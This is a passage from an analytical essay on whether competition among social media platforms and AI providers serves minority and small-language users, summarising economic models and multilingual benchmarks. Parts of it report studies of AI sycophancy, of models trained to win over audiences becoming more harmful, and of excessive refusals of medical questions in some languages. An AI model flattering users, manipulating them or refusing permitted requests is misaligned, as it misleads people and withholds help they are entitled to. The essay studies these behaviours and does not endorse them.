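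The researchers also suggested other reasons, such as uneven pressure from regulators. In January 2024 Thierry Breton, then the EU commissioner responsible for the DSA, said that the lack of Irish-language moderators on some platforms was a "point of vulnerability" during riots in Ireland (Brussels Signal's *Lack of Irish language moderators on social media a vulnerability, Breton says* (2024)). Nearly everyone who speaks Irish also speaks English, so a platform would lose very few users by ignoring the language. The people at risk from a riot may not speak Irish, in which case demand from Irish speakers would not give platforms a reason to protect them.

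### What the 2026 reports add

Since July 2025 the platforms have had to report in a common format. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) examined the first reports, which cover the second half of 2025. Facebook and Instagram gave accuracy figures for their moderation in all 24 official EU languages. LinkedIn gave them for 22 and X for seven.

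These aren't counts of moderators, so they can't show whether the 16 million has grown or shrunk. They slightly weaken the argument from size. By the percentages in the table, LinkedIn has about 50 million EU users and X about 114 million, yet LinkedIn reported on three times as many languages. Belonging to Microsoft may help LinkedIn, and X's owner may care less.

Trujillo and colleagues found faults in all eight platforms' reports. YouTube claimed 47 million monthly users in the Netherlands, which has 18 million residents. Instagram and X also reported suspiciously high numbers for some countries. This matters because the estimate of users without moderators relies on the same kind of figures. The EU's database of individual moderation decisions received 630 million entries from the eight platforms in those six months, but it doesn't record the language of the post. According to Papaevangelou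 and Votta's study *Trading nuance for scale?* (2025), as summarised by AlgoSoc, this makes it difficult to assess moderation in small languages.

### When rivals moderate less

Most social media platforms earn their money from advertising, so they have to satisfy both users and advertisers. In *Content Moderation and Advertising in Social Media Platforms*, Madio and Quinn (2024) model a platform that chooses a price for advertisements and a level of moderation m, from 0 (remove nothing) to 1 (remove everything unsafe). "Unsafe" content is legal but unpleasant enough to embarrass a brand, and the amount left after moderation is 1 − m.

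A user's benefit from joining is

u + φ(1 − m) − γa,

where u is the value of ordinary posts, a is the number of advertisements and γ is how much each one annoys. The important term is φ, which is positive if users enjoy unsafe content and negative if they dislike it. An advertiser's benefit is

rn − λ(1 − m) − p,

where n is the number of users, r the value of reaching each one, λ the damage to the brand and p the price.

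More moderation always pleases advertisers directly, but if users enjoy unsafe content, moderation also drives some of them away, and advertisers then reach fewer people. A platform without rivals removes nothing when the damage to brands (λ) is smaller than the value of the users whom the content attracts (φr). The loss of users can be large. Tumblr, a blogging site, lost nearly 30% of its traffic after it banned pornography in late 2018 to please advertisers.

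Now add a second, similar platform. Each user joins one of the two and advertisers use both. Users who can switch easily will leave a platform with too many advertisements, so competition pushes each platform to carry fewer. It then has less to gain from keeping advertisers happy, and so less reason to moderate. But if users dislike unsafe content, they will also move to the cleaner platform, which is a reason to moderate more. In the model, fiercer competition raises moderation only if

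−φ > λγ/2.

With λ = 0.4 and γ = 0.5, for example, users' dislike has to exceed 0.1. Below that, competition lowers moderation.

*User-generated content, strategic moderation, and advertising* (Madio and Quinn, 2020), an earlier version of the paper, assumed that users on average dislike moderation and concluded that fiercer competition always reduces it. The 2024 version drops this assumption, and the result then depends on what users want. The main question is therefore whether users dislike unsafe content enough to switch platforms.

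The evidence is mixed. In a survey that Liu and colleagues cite, 80% of people wanted platforms to remove hate speech such as racial slurs. But Madio and Quinn cite a field experiment on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube in which toxic content increased engagement, so people may spend longer on a page with slurs even if they want the slurs removed.

The model treats all users as alike, which hides the problem for a minority user group. Madio and Quinn write that a platform with two kinds of user would go by the larger group, though their footnote says it would weigh the overall view among users. If it goes by the average, the minority's losses at least count. Suppose 5% of users are targets of abuse who each lose 1, while the other 95% are mildly amused and each gain 0.02. The average is −0.031, well short of the average loss of 0.1 needed for competition to increase moderation, so competition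 makes the platform moderate less, although the targets would gladly leave. If the targets were 20% of users, the average would be −0.184 and competition would make the platform moderate more. A small group again falls below a threshold, this time without any fixed cost.

Advertisers could make up for this if they cared about the same abuse. I doubt many care about abuse in Greek, because posts that English-speaking journalists can't read do a global brand little harm.

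The model also implies that funding small-language work through a tax on advertising revenue would reduce moderation, because each advertiser would be worth less to the platform.

### Advertising or subscriptions

Liu and colleagues left competition out and asked how a single platform would moderate under each way of making money. They place users on a scale x from 0 (mild) to 1 (extreme). People get a benefit αx from posting, so extreme users care more about it. They also get a benefit v from reading, minus the discomfort of every post more extreme than their own. The platform removes everything above a limit y. A user at x then gets

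αx + v − (y² − x²)/2.

An advertising platform wants as many users as possible. The mildest person, at x = 0, joins only if v is at least y²/2, where y is the platform's limit. The platform therefore lowers its limit to √(2v), since a lower limit would only lose the users with the highest x. A subscription platform can charge the mildest person at most v − y²/2. If everyone below y pays this price, its revenue is y(v − y²/2), which is highest at y = √(2v/3). This limit is stricter than the advertising platform's because a subscription platform can charge more when its users are milder.

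That holds when people care little about posting. If they care more, the subscription platform may do better by dropping moderation and charging extreme users a high price. With v = 0.32, the results are:

| How much users care about posting | Advertising platform | Subscription platform |
|---|---|---|
| A little (α = 0.2) | Removes the most extreme 20% of posts; 80% of people join | Removes the most extreme 54%; 46% join |
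| More (α = 0.6) | Removes the most extreme 20%; 80% join | Removes nothing; the most extreme 34% join |

So subscriptions should produce both the strictest platforms and the most permissive ones. Liu and colleagues checked the policies of 103 platforms. Only two didn't moderate at all, and both relied mainly on subscriptions. Platforms funded by advertising tended to have looser policies than the other subscription platforms. These findings fit the prediction, but two platforms are weak evidence.

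Liu and colleagues rate posts on a single scale of extremeness, which assumes that users roughly agree on which posts are extreme. That assumption is plausible for videos of beheadings, but it is weaker for content that targets minorities. Most users may find a joke about Roma people mild, in which case it stays under the limit whoever is paying the platform.

### Twitter after the sale

Musk took over Twitter in October 2022, intending to relax its moderation. GroupM, the world's biggest buyer of advertising, classed the platform as high-risk, and brands such as Balenciaga paused their advertising or left, Madio and Quinn report. Advertisers behaved as the model predicts, but Musk did not, since a platform maximising its advertising income would have moderated more to win them back. The company, renamed X, gave freedom of speech as its reason, forcefully in its 2023 report to the EU and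 less so after that. An owner who can afford to lose advertisers can ignore them, and then whether the platform has rivals is a poor guide to how it will moderate.

Abuse was already common before Twitter's sale. In the sample from September 2022, 80% of hateful tweets were still online five months later. Tonneau and colleagues found that hateful tweets were hardly more likely to disappear than ordinary ones, whereas scams were 29 percentage points more likely to disappear and adult content was 17 points more likely. Violent hate was about as likely to disappear as other hate. Scams annoy nearly every user and adult content worries advertisers, while hate speech mainly affects small groups. I think this is the clearest sign in the social media evidence that platforms give more weight to the wishes of most users and advertisers than to those of small groups.

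The audit's five months run past the sale, but the old moderation team stayed for roughly the first month, and leaving out accounts that the new owner reinstated made no difference. The audit is therefore a baseline and can't show how much abuse rose or fell under Musk. Outsiders can't easily repeat it because it depended on access to Twitter's data that researchers had before the sale. X also blacks out many of the moderation figures in its risk reports to the EU.

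Platforms publish user totals by country, which can't show whether the targets of abuse left. An earlier experiment suggests that moderation affects how much they use a platform. Jiménez-Durán (2021), in *The Economics of Content Moderation*, reported randomly chosen hateful posts to Twitter, which made the company more likely to remove them. The people who wrote the posts carried on as before, but the people they had attacked became more active. A platform therefore earns something by protecting the targets of abuse, and how much it earns depends on how many of them there are.

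### Meta loosens its rules

In January 2025 Meta changed its rules to allow more derogatory language, particularly about immigrants and trans people. It also ended its fact-checking programme in the United States. Bernard (2025), in *Platforms Report to EU Regulators Under DSA*, compared the platforms' reports to the EU that year with their previous ones. Meta said it wanted more public debate and fewer wrongful removals, and that it had assessed the risks beforehand. Wrongful removals do harm people, including members of minorities when software mistakes a quoted slur for an attack.

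The Media Leader notes that advertisers complained about Meta, but no lasting boycott followed. This is probably because brands can't give up Facebook and Instagram as easily as X. Brands including Adidas, Unilever and Coca-Cola had pulled advertisements from Facebook in 2020, so they were willing to do it in principle. If this explanation is right, Meta's size weakened one of the few commercial pressures that might have helped minorities.

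Most of Meta's rivals loosened their own rules instead of using the chance to win over the people Meta had offended. YouTube removed gender identity from its hate-speech policy, and LinkedIn dropped its bans on misgendering trans people and using their former names. Someone who had left X for Threads, Meta's competing service, would have found the rules loosened there as well. Bernard thinks the American companies were following the Trump administration. A government that wants looser rules has an easier time when it has only a few companies to pressure, just as Massachusetts could get accessible software in 2008 by negotiating with one dominant company.

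TikTok doesn't fit that explanation well, since it added gender identity to its list of protected categories even though it depended on the administration's goodwill more than any other platform. But a platform can strengthen its written rules while weakening enforcement. The Media Leader reported that TikTok was putting hundreds of British moderation jobs at risk as it turned to AI.

The figures on enforcement are hard to interpret. YouTube removed slightly more videos for hate speech in the first quarter of 2025 than in the second quarter of 2024 but only a quarter as many comments, which could mean weaker enforcement or fewer hateful comments. Appeals Centre Europe, an independent body that reviews platforms' decisions under the DSA, overturned 70% of the decisions it reviewed between April 2025 and March 2026 to leave reported hate speech up, according to *EU moderation watchdog says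 social media giants hate taking down hate speech* (Page, 2026). The posts attacked migrants, Roma communities and religious minorities, among others. The platforms' overall error rate is surely lower, because people choose which decisions to appeal. The Centre criticised Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and YouTube, so none of the four was an obviously better platform for users to move to.

Fines could make moderation more worthwhile for a platform. The British maximum is 10% of worldwide turnover, far above the 1.3% that Tonneau and colleagues estimate for English. But Germany already had a removal law with fines of up to €50 million when they took their sample, and Twitter removed no more hate in German than in other languages. Madio and Quinn cite other research that found less hate in German tweets about migration and religion after the law came in, so the law may have changed what people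 posted more than what Twitter removed.

In the United States, Meta replaced fact-checkers with a system modelled on X's Community Notes. Volunteers write corrections, and a note appears only if people who usually disagree with each other rate it helpful. This costs a company very little, but it needs enough volunteers on each side in every language. Stewart, Greenwold and Marselo (2025), in *Community Notes*, found that participation varies greatly between languages and that time alone doesn't close the gaps. *Two Fault Lines* (2026) raises the same worry about Greek, which may have too few raters even if they represent every political view. Meta's 2025 report to the EU still lists fact-checking among its measures, but with less emphasis than the year before.

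## Can rival AI providers serve users whom none of them aims to please?

When Meta loosened its rules in 2025, most rival platforms did the same, so the people it had offended had nowhere much better to go. Rivals are more useful to a user when they want different things from her. A drug company's chatbot for doctors may favour that company's drugs. But if every drug company offers one, each would rather give a doctor honest advice than leave her to follow a rival's biased advice. *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (Collina, Goel et al., 2026) proves that this kind of competition can serve a user almost as well as a perfectly loyal provider would.

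The providers in their model aren't trying to sell subscriptions. Each wants the user to do something, such as prescribe a certain drug, and its payoff depends on what she does even if she took her advice from a rival. The game has three steps:

1. Each provider commits to a *policy*, a rule for what its AI will say at any point in a conversation. It can't change the policy later, because training a model is slow and expensive.
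2. The user tries the models and picks the one that will serve her best over all the questions she expects to ask.
3. She talks to that model, decides what to do, and everyone receives a payoff.

The theorem describes the *Nash equilibria* of this game, the situations in which no provider can do better by changing only its own policy.

### A judge with two biased advisers

In an example in the paper's appendix, a judge takes advice from a prosecutor and a defence lawyer. These advisers could equally be AI providers. Two thirds of defendants are guilty, and the advisers know which ones, but the judge doesn't.

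| What the judge does | Judge's payoff | Prosecutor's payoff | Defence lawyer's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convicts a guilty defendant | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Acquits a guilty defendant | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Convicts an innocent defendant | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Acquits an innocent defendant | 2 | 0 | 2 |

The prosecutor always prefers a conviction and the defence lawyer always prefers an acquittal, so neither adviser shares the judge's aims. But in every row, the judge's payoff is the sum of the two advisers' payoffs.

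If the prosecutor is the only adviser, he reveals nothing. The judge then convicts everybody, because most defendants are guilty, and averages 1.67. A defence lawyer advising alone would call every innocent defendant innocent, along with half of the guilty ones. This is just accurate enough that the judge acquits anyone he calls innocent, and she again averages 1.67. If she knew the whole truth, she would average 2.

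Now suppose the judge can choose which adviser to listen to. If both told the truth, the prosecutor would average 1.33 and the defence lawyer 0.67. If she listens to the silent prosecutor, the defence lawyer gets nothing, so he gains by offering the truth, and she switches to him. If she listens to the defence lawyer's half-truths, the prosecutor averages only 0.67, so he gains by offering the truth. The advisers' payoffs add up to the judge's, so any advice that leaves her below 2 must leave one of them with less than the truth would give him. That adviser would then offer the truth, so every equilibrium gives her 2.

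Two advisers aren't enough without this rivalry. Collina and colleagues use the example to show that if each adviser acts as though the other didn't exist, the judge still averages only 1.67, even when she hears both. Two advisers with the same bias don't help her either. If both are prosecutors, each averages 1.67 by staying silent and 1.33 by telling the truth, so neither speaks.

### The general condition

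Write u for the user's payoff and U₁ to Uₖ for the payoffs of k providers, all on a scale from 0 to 1. The theorem needs non-negative weights w₁ to wₖ and a constant c such that, whatever the user does and whatever the facts are,

w₁U₁ + … + wₖUₖ + c

is within ε of u. In every equilibrium she then gets at least what a perfectly loyal provider would give her, minus 2ε. If ε is 0.05, she loses at most 0.1. The weights can't be negative because a negative weight would mean that she gains when that provider loses, and a provider won't offer a policy that makes it worse off.

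The drug companies meet the condition because a sale gained by one company is lost by another, so their biases cancel out. Biases can also cancel if every provider tries to serve the user and makes independent random mistakes. Collina and colleagues give a formula for a sufficient number of providers, which yields 254 for two possible actions, two possible states of the world, an error of at most 0.1 and 95% confidence. Fewer may be enough, but three companies lead the AI market, so random mistakes look like a weak basis for the guarantee.

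In simulated markets with up to six providers, the user always did at least as well as the theorem guarantees. Adding a second provider usually brought a significant gain, so the benefit doesn't depend on having many providers.

### One policy for each user, or one for everybody

The judge has only one set of aims, but a chatbot serves millions of people who want different things. *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) extends the model to many users and compares two games. In the *personalised game*, a provider commits to a separate policy for each user, as a chatbot with accounts and memory can. In the *anonymous game*, it commits to one policy for everybody, as the maker of an open-weight model does.

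The *weak condition* requires each provider's payoff to split into parts, one for each user, each depending only on what that user does. It also requires each user's payoff to be a non-negative weighted sum of the parts that concern her. When both requirements hold, every user does nearly as well in every equilibrium of the personalised game as she would with a loyal provider. If a user were doing badly, at least one provider would gain by offering her a better policy, and could do so without affecting anyone else.

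The same condition doesn't protect users in the anonymous game. This example is the paper's, with numbers and a story added. Two shopkeepers want to know which of 20 suppliers is cheapest. Each gains 1 by ordering from the cheapest supplier, 0.1 by not ordering, and nothing by ordering from any other supplier. A random guess gains 0.05 on average, so without help neither orders. Provider A gets 0.25 if the first shopkeeper orders correctly and 0.75 if the second doesn't order. Provider B's interests are the reverse.

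If A must tell both shopkeepers or neither, telling them cuts its payoff from 0.75 to 0.25. The same is true for B, so both providers say nothing, and each shopkeeper gets 0.1 instead of 1. The good outcome is also an equilibrium, because if both providers already named the supplier, neither could keep it secret by withholding the name. The theorem proves that a market can get stuck in the bad equilibrium.

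With separate policies, A tells the first shopkeeper in private, B responds by telling the second, and both shopkeepers get 1. Each provider ends up with 0.25, down from 0.75 when both were silent. Collina and colleagues compare this to an older result in which firms that can quote each customer a different price push one another's prices down to cost. They also point out that personalisation is dangerous with only one provider, which can mislead each user in whatever way suits it. So in this model a minority user group gains from personalisation only if providers compete.

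Users can still do well in the anonymous game under a *strong condition*. Each provider's whole payoff must be a non-negative sum of the users' own payoffs, so that no provider gains from keeping anybody ignorant. If one policy is also best for everybody, such as telling each user all the provider knows, then every user does well. Otherwise, a provider can use its first message to ask users who they are and then treat them differently. Nobody in the model has a reason to lie, but a real user might not want to tell a company that she is deaf or that she is 13.

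### What a small weight does to the guarantee

The personalised result seems very good for small groups, because it gives one user in ten million the same guarantee as everyone else. The proof requires that a provider care at least slightly about each user and that its payoff split exactly into separate parts.

If the split is only approximate, the promise weakens for exactly the people whom providers value least. The extra loss is

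2ε_P × (w₁/λ₁ + … + wₖ/λₖ),

where ε_P is the error in the split and λ is the weight that each provider gives the user. Suppose her interests are an equal mix of two providers' and ε_P is 0.001. If both give her a weight of 0.5, she can lose another 0.004. If both give her a weight of 0.01, she can lose 0.2, a fifth of the whole scale.

The theorem's guarantee does not apply to a user whose actions have a weight of zero for every provider, because its condition requires at least one provider to care what each user does. It does cover a user from whom a provider wants the wrong thing. A drug company has a stake in what doctors prescribe, but it is hard to name a company with a stake in how well a chatbot answers in Māori.

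### A newcomer

New users keep joining a market, and some may not meet the conditions for the guarantee. In the personalised game, a provider's policy towards a newcomer doesn't affect its policy towards existing users. Existing users therefore keep their guarantee whoever joins, but the newcomer has none.

In the anonymous game, adding a user can make every existing user worse off. The proof starts with one provider and one user, who must choose between two equally likely answers. She gets 1 for the right answer, 2/3 for declining to choose and 0 for the wrong answer. The provider gets 1/2 if she is right and 1/3 if she declines, so it tells her the answer. Then a second user arrives with the same payoffs as the first, but the provider wants her to decline. Each user now accounts for half of the provider's payoff. Telling both users the answer earns it 1/4, while staying silent earns it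 1/6 + 1/2, or 2/3. It therefore stays silent, and the first user's payoff falls from 1 to 2/3.

If the provider could treat the two users separately, it would tell only the first, for a payoff of 3/4. A second provider with the same interests wouldn't necessarily help in the anonymous game, because each provider would still prefer that both stay silent.

This newcomer is unusual in what the provider wants from her. With these payoffs, she must also account for more than a seventh of the provider's total before it falls silent. A small group arriving in the market wouldn't account for that much, but a large new customer could, and a small group already there might then lose the help it had.

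### The test on survey answers

Collina and colleagues tested whether real groups and models come close to meeting the two conditions. They used OpinionQA, a 2023 dataset that compares Americans' answers to Pew Research Center surveys with those of language models. Demographic groups stood for the users and language models for the providers. The questions came from a 2017 survey about gender and health and a 2021 survey about the economy and democracy. The researchers divided respondents in nine ways, including by religion, income, age, race and political ideology.

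The researchers set an answer's value to a group as the share of the group that chose it, and its value to a model as the probability that the model would give it. For the weak condition, they looked for the non-negative mix of models that best matched each group. For the strong condition, they looked for the mix of groups that best matched each model. In both cases they fitted the weights on four fifths of the questions and measured the error on the rest, rotating so that each question was held out once.

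The weak condition fit the data fairly well. The best mix of models came much closer to a group's answers than the best single model or a plain average of the models, and the error fell as the researchers added models. Collina and colleagues had earlier found similar results in a test with individual respondents and nine models.

The strong condition was harder to meet, with an error 30% to 40% larger for the same number of models, though the two errors measure slightly different things. The guarantee is that the loss is at most 2 × error × *transfer factor*, and the transfer factor is large when no model gives a group much weight.

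| Number of models | Transfer factor of the worst-served group |
|---|---|
| 1 | From about 7 with the best model to over 10,000 with the worst (political ideology) |
| 2 to 3 | Lower by orders of magnitude, and stable for most ways of dividing people |
| 4 to 5 | Stable for religious groups too |

Even a factor of 7 is demanding, since the error would have to be below about 0.007 to keep the loss under 0.1. Adding models still made a large difference, and most of the improvement came with the second and third.

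The hardest groups to match weren't always small. Among political groups, the very conservative were hardest to match in both surveys. Among religious groups, Protestants were hardest in 2017 and agnostics in 2021, and among income groups in 2021, people earning $100,000 or more were hardest. Errors for the hardest groups were 5% to 20% above the average for their category. Mormon and Jewish respondents depended heavily on a few models, so they would lose more than others if one of those models left the market. As the number of groups rose from two to five, the worst-served group's transfer factor grew faster than the error shrank.

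This tests the theorem's conditions, not competition, since the models weren't competing for anyone. The theorem needs a close fit on every question, but the researchers measured the average error, which can be small even if the fit is terrible on the few questions that matter most to a group. They also assumed that providers give every group equal weight whatever its size, which removes the disadvantage that defines a minority user group. Finally, survey answers are opinions, and mixing the opinions of several models can't show whether a blind woman who asks what is on a menu will get an accurate answer.

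### Does the user know which model serves her best?

The user in these proofs knows each provider's policy and always picks the right provider. *AI Sycophancy from Surprise-Based Verification* (Cheng and Reshidi, 2026) drops that assumption. A company advertises what its model does best, such as mathematics, which tells a user little about how reliable it is on Welsh tenancy law, so she has to judge that from its answers. The company wants her to think its model is as reliable on her topic as on the advertised ones, because otherwise she will leave for another assistant.

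A reliable source has better evidence, so it will more often contradict what a user already believes. If she checks every answer equally often, a weaker model looks most reliable when it exaggerates. If she checks surprising answers much more often, some of the answers that serve the company best lean towards what she already believes, because she checks those less. Telling the truth is never the company's best policy, however she checks. This result differs from Collina's theorem because of what the user knows, and members of small groups probably know least, since few benchmarks cover their questions.

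Experiments suggest that ordinary users judge better than this. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, gave 1,500 people ten decisions each, on matters such as investments and public policy. Some people decided alone, while others first talked to either an ordinary chatbot or one instructed to be more sycophantic. Even the ordinary chatbot gave 63% more arguments for a person's first inclination than against it. Yet it brought people who leaned in opposite directions closer together and made them more accurate on questions with a right answer. People found the more sycophantic version less useful and less enjoyable, and there was weaker evidence that they were less keen to use it again. Conlon and Schwardmann also sent the same opening messages to 102 other models from 17 companies and found no rise in sycophancy over time.

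So the market doesn't seem to reward ever more flattery. It may still reward the current amount, which Conlon and Schwardmann think could be close to what users like best. Research that Cheng and Reshidi cite found that people trust and prefer sycophantic models, even though such models harm their judgement. The 30 decisions were also ones a sensible adult can weigh up in a few minutes, so they don't show how well a lonely teenager would choose.

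Providers may also learn to win people over without serving them. *Moloch's Bargain* (2025) trained language models to win customers, voters and social media audiences in simulations. As the models got better at this, their harmful behaviour increased. Collina's user can't be won over this way because she can't misjudge a policy.

### Knowledge, costs and prices

Competition in these models makes providers share what they already know, but it doesn't make them learn anything new. The benchmark in the extended model is what a loyal provider could do using only the information that all the qualifying providers have in common. If one company has good Māori data and the others have almost none, the theorem guarantees Māori speakers only what a loyal provider could do with the little that all of them know.

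In the model, providers can also give each user her own policy at no cost. A real provider pays a fixed cost to adapt its product to a group, so it may leave out a small one. The model also has no prices, so a blind student can choose the best image descriptions on the market even if they come with a $200-a-month subscription. With prices, she would choose the best she could afford, and a provider might reserve its most helpful policy for people who pay.

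### Harm to other people

Perfect alignment in these papers means loyalty to the user. A perfectly loyal provider would help a man harass his former partner, and so would the competitive market. The papers don't count her payoff because she isn't a user. In a milder case that Conlon and Schwardmann describe, people who talked to a flattering AI about a quarrel were less willing to repair it than people who talked to one with the opposite instructions. People targeted by abuse on social media are in the same position as the former partner. Giving users exactly what they want can therefore hurt members of a minority who aren't the users, even though it protects those who are.

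### Will the providers' biases differ?

The argument depends on providers wanting different things, and economists disagree about whether competition keeps them different. Raghavan (2024), in *Competition and Diversity in Generative AI*, argues that it does, because a model that gives the same answers as its rivals is worth little. He tested this by having language models play Scattergories, a word game that rewards correct answers nobody else has thought of. Chatbots don't always benefit from being different in this way, since a user who wants a train time doesn't mind if every other chatbot gives the same one.

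Wei, Shi and Zhang (2026), in *Market Games for Generative Models*, find the opposite in some markets. Their platforms each pick one model from a shared pool and compete for market share. If one type of user is a large enough majority, every platform picks that group's favourite. Adding a model to the pool can also lower average quality. In one example, two platforms use different models, each suited to one group of users, and average quality is 0.85. A third model then becomes available that serves both groups well enough that both platforms adopt it. Average quality falls to 0.84, and the group that loses the most had previously had a model suited to it.

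When Wei and colleagues simulated a market with five image generators and six groups of users, adding platforms raised users' average welfare, but adding a model that closely resembled the leader only made the platforms more alike. The simulated platforms couldn't offer different models to different users, though real companies can, so the result is closer to Collina's anonymous game than to the personalised one.

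A small group needs AI providers whose incentives conflict on the issue that affects it, and general variety among providers doesn't guarantee that. The judge did well because one of her advisers gained whenever the other misled her. Ten AI companies might have ten different political leanings and still all earn more when a lonely user keeps chatting until three in the morning. Like a judge's advisers who are all prosecutors, none of them would gain by correcting the others.

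## Do competing AI systems work equally well for small groups?

The user in Collina's model gains from competition because rivals with conflicting aims together give her better advice than any of them would alone. Whether competition helps an Odia speaker or a man who stutters depends on how well existing products work for them. Researchers can test this by giving several companies' systems the same questions or recordings and comparing the results by group. Members of a group can gain by switching if one system works well for them and the rest work badly, but not if all of them work badly.

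### Most languages have at least one good provider

For *Global PIQA* (2025), more than 350 researchers from over 65 countries wrote and checked common-sense questions in their own languages. One part of the test has the same 103 questions, each with four possible answers, in 131 language varieties. In 125 of these, at least one model got 90% or more of the questions right. The models tested included GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

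In the worst cases, the best model scored 66% in Urhobo, 60% in Isoko, 37% in Idoma and 33% in Ekpeye, all Nigerian languages. Random guessing would score 25%, so an Ekpeye speaker gains almost nothing by choosing carefully, while speakers of nearly all the other languages can get good answers if they pick the right model. The test also includes questions that speakers wrote about their own lives, often about local food or customs. The best model's score in Lingala fell from 92% on the translated questions to 72% on the speaker-written ones, even though those have only two possible answers.

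Companies' systems differ more on harder tests. On low-resource Indian languages, *IndicParam* (2025) reports scores of 54.9% for Gemini 2.5, 44.9% for GPT-5, 42.0% for Claude 4.5 and 41.6% for the open-weight DeepSeek 3.2. A user who switched from Claude to Gemini would get about 13 more correct answers per hundred questions on this test.

*DeepSEA* (2026) compares newer models on Southeast Asian languages. In question answering, Gemini 3.7 Flash scored 87.9 in English and 81.7 in the low-resource languages, while GPT-5.6 Luna scored 73.8 and 65.8. Gemini did better in the low-resource languages than Luna did in English, so the choice of provider mattered more than the language. The open-weight models did much worse in the low-resource languages, which makes them a poor alternative for speakers whom the big companies neglect.

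Google led both tests, possibly because it has worked on translation and search in these languages for many years. If so, the speakers benefit more from one very large company's range of work than from competition between chatbots.

Some of the measured gaps between languages come from the tests themselves. In *Mind the Gap... or Not?* (2025), GPT-5 lost 17.6% of its English accuracy when it answered in French, sometimes a bigger loss than in Swahili or Telugu. French has plenty of training data, and the paper traces part of such gaps to mistranslated questions and scoring details. A gap of a few points between two providers on a hundred translated questions is therefore weak evidence of a real difference.

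### The price of a sentence

A *tokenizer* splits text into tokens, the units developers pay for, using a fixed list of fragments learned mostly from English. So it splits an Odia sentence into many more tokens than the same sentence in English. The developer pays more for the same content, the answer takes longer, and less text fits into the model's memory.

Arimbur, Ghosh and Sam (2026), in *The Indic Token Tax in 2026*, counted the tokens in 2,009 sentences translated into the languages of India. Somide (2026), in *The African Language Tax*, did the same for African languages. The table gives the ratio of tokens in a sentence to tokens in its English version.

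| Language | GPT-4 | GPT-4o and GPT-5 | A rival that does better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi | 4.8 | 1.6 | 1.3 (Sarvam 30B) |
| Odia | 12.5 | 5.0 | 1.4 (Sarvam 30B) |
| Santali | 12.8 | 13.7 | 1.8 (Sarvam 30B) |
| Amharic | 9.7 | 7.4 | 2.5 (Google's Gemma 4) |
| Bambara in the N'Ko alphabet | 8.8 | 8.9 | 6.0 (Alibaba's Qwen 3) |

Sarvam, an Indian company, builds models for Indian languages, and the penalty for Odia on its tokenizer is only slightly larger than the one for Hindi. Bambara written in Latin letters needs only 2.0 times as many tokens as English on GPT-5, so most of the penalty in the last row falls on people who use their own alphabet.

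The bill also depends on the price per token. Arimbur and colleagues estimated the cost of a customer-support bot that handles 100,000 chats a month. On GPT-4o it would cost about 56,600 rupees in English and 283,600 in Odia. On Sarvam's 105B model the Odia version would cost 5,100. Most of that saving comes from Sarvam's lower price, since its English version is also 16 times cheaper than GPT-4o's. They didn't test whether the answers were as good.

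Languages that cost less to use don't necessarily get more accurate answers. Somide compared the token penalty with GPT-4o's accuracy in 15 African languages and found no relationship (a correlation of 0.04). GPT-4o averaged 37% on tests in Wolof, which needs 1.5 times as many tokens as English, and 59% in Amharic, which needs 7.4 times as many. The penalty depends mainly on the script, and accuracy depends mainly on how much text in the language the company had for training.

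Buyers comparing companies should look at the price per document. *The Invisible Language Tax* (Serval, 2026) found that the current Claude tokenizer needs 84,000 tokens for an English text that the other tokenizers encode in 52,000 to 54,000. Its French penalty relative to English, 1.45, is about average, so a French document also takes far more tokens than it would with the others.

Serval also ran an experiment that helps explain why the penalties persist. He trained tokenizers with room for 50,000 fragments and changed only the share of French in the training text. Raising that share from zero to a quarter cut the French penalty from about 1.8 to 1.17. Raising it to three quarters saved only another 2.3% of French tokens and made English text take 3.8% more tokens. A company that adds Odia fragments to a list of fixed length has to drop others. But it can also lengthen the list, and a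 language needs only a small share of the list to get most of the benefit.

Serval and Arimbur's team both work for companies that have built their own tokenizers. Anyone can repeat their counts, though, because most of the tokenizers are public.

### Safety in other languages

Companies usually test their safeguards most thoroughly in English. *AfriGuard* (2026) found that models refused unsafe requests less often in most of the ten African languages it tested than in English translations of the same requests. Amharic and Swahili were partial exceptions.

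Safety differs a great deal between providers. *IndicSafe* (2026) tested ten models with 6,000 prompts across 12 South Asian languages. Qwen's answers were unsafe 49.5% of the time, Mistral's 45.5% and GPT-4o's 20.7%. Grok 3 gave a safe answer 84% of the time, while Claude Sonnet refused 27% of the prompts. In *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026), two models differed by up to 31 percentage points in Kiswahili on the same category of test.

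These gaps are as large as any in the quality tests, but users are much less likely to act on them. A Tamil speaker soon notices clumsy Tamil but has no reason to test how often a chatbot refuses dangerous requests.

Excessive refusals also harm small groups. *HealMed* (2026) measured how often models refused to answer medical questions in nine languages. GPT-4o never refused in English but refused 1.5% of questions in Swahili and 2.0% in Zulu. GPT-5.4 refused 0.06% of questions across all nine languages and Gemini 3 Flash refused none, so this problem has almost disappeared from the newer models.

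### Accents, dialects and impaired speech

Researchers measure speech recognition by the *word error rate*, the number of words a system gets wrong, leaves out or adds, divided by the number of words spoken. *A Sociophonetic Analysis of Racial Bias in Commercial ASR Systems* (Scott, Liang and colleagues, 2025) tested four companies' systems in 2022 on recordings of 16 people from the north-western United States, four from each of four ethnic groups. *Benchmarking Commercial Speech Recognition and Multimodal Large Language Models on Dysarthric Speech* (Alsayegh and Masood, 2025) tested eight services in September 2025 on eight people with dysarthria, slurred or slow speech caused by conditions such as cerebral palsy.

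| Speakers | Best service | Worst service |
|---|---|---|
| White | 7% (Amazon) | 21% (IBM) |
| African American | 9% (Amazon) | 26% (Google) |
| Mexican American | 13% (Amazon) | 35% (IBM) |
| Yakama | 12% (Amazon) | 24% (Apple) |
| Mild dysarthria | 0.9% (GPT-4o) | 7.6% (Gemini 2.5 Flash) |
| Moderate dysarthria | 17.7% (Whisper) | 31.6% (Gemini 2.5 Flash) |
| Severe dysarthria | 51.8% (AssemblyAI) | 68.8% (Gemini 2.5 Flash) |

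Switching from Google to Amazon would have cut errors for an African American speaker by almost two thirds, to below the 14% rate for a white speaker using Apple's system. Scott and colleagues describe the racial gaps as consistent across the systems, but in their figures IBM's system has a 21% error rate for both white and African American speakers. The exact sizes of the gaps are unreliable because each group had only four people, who read out lists of words.

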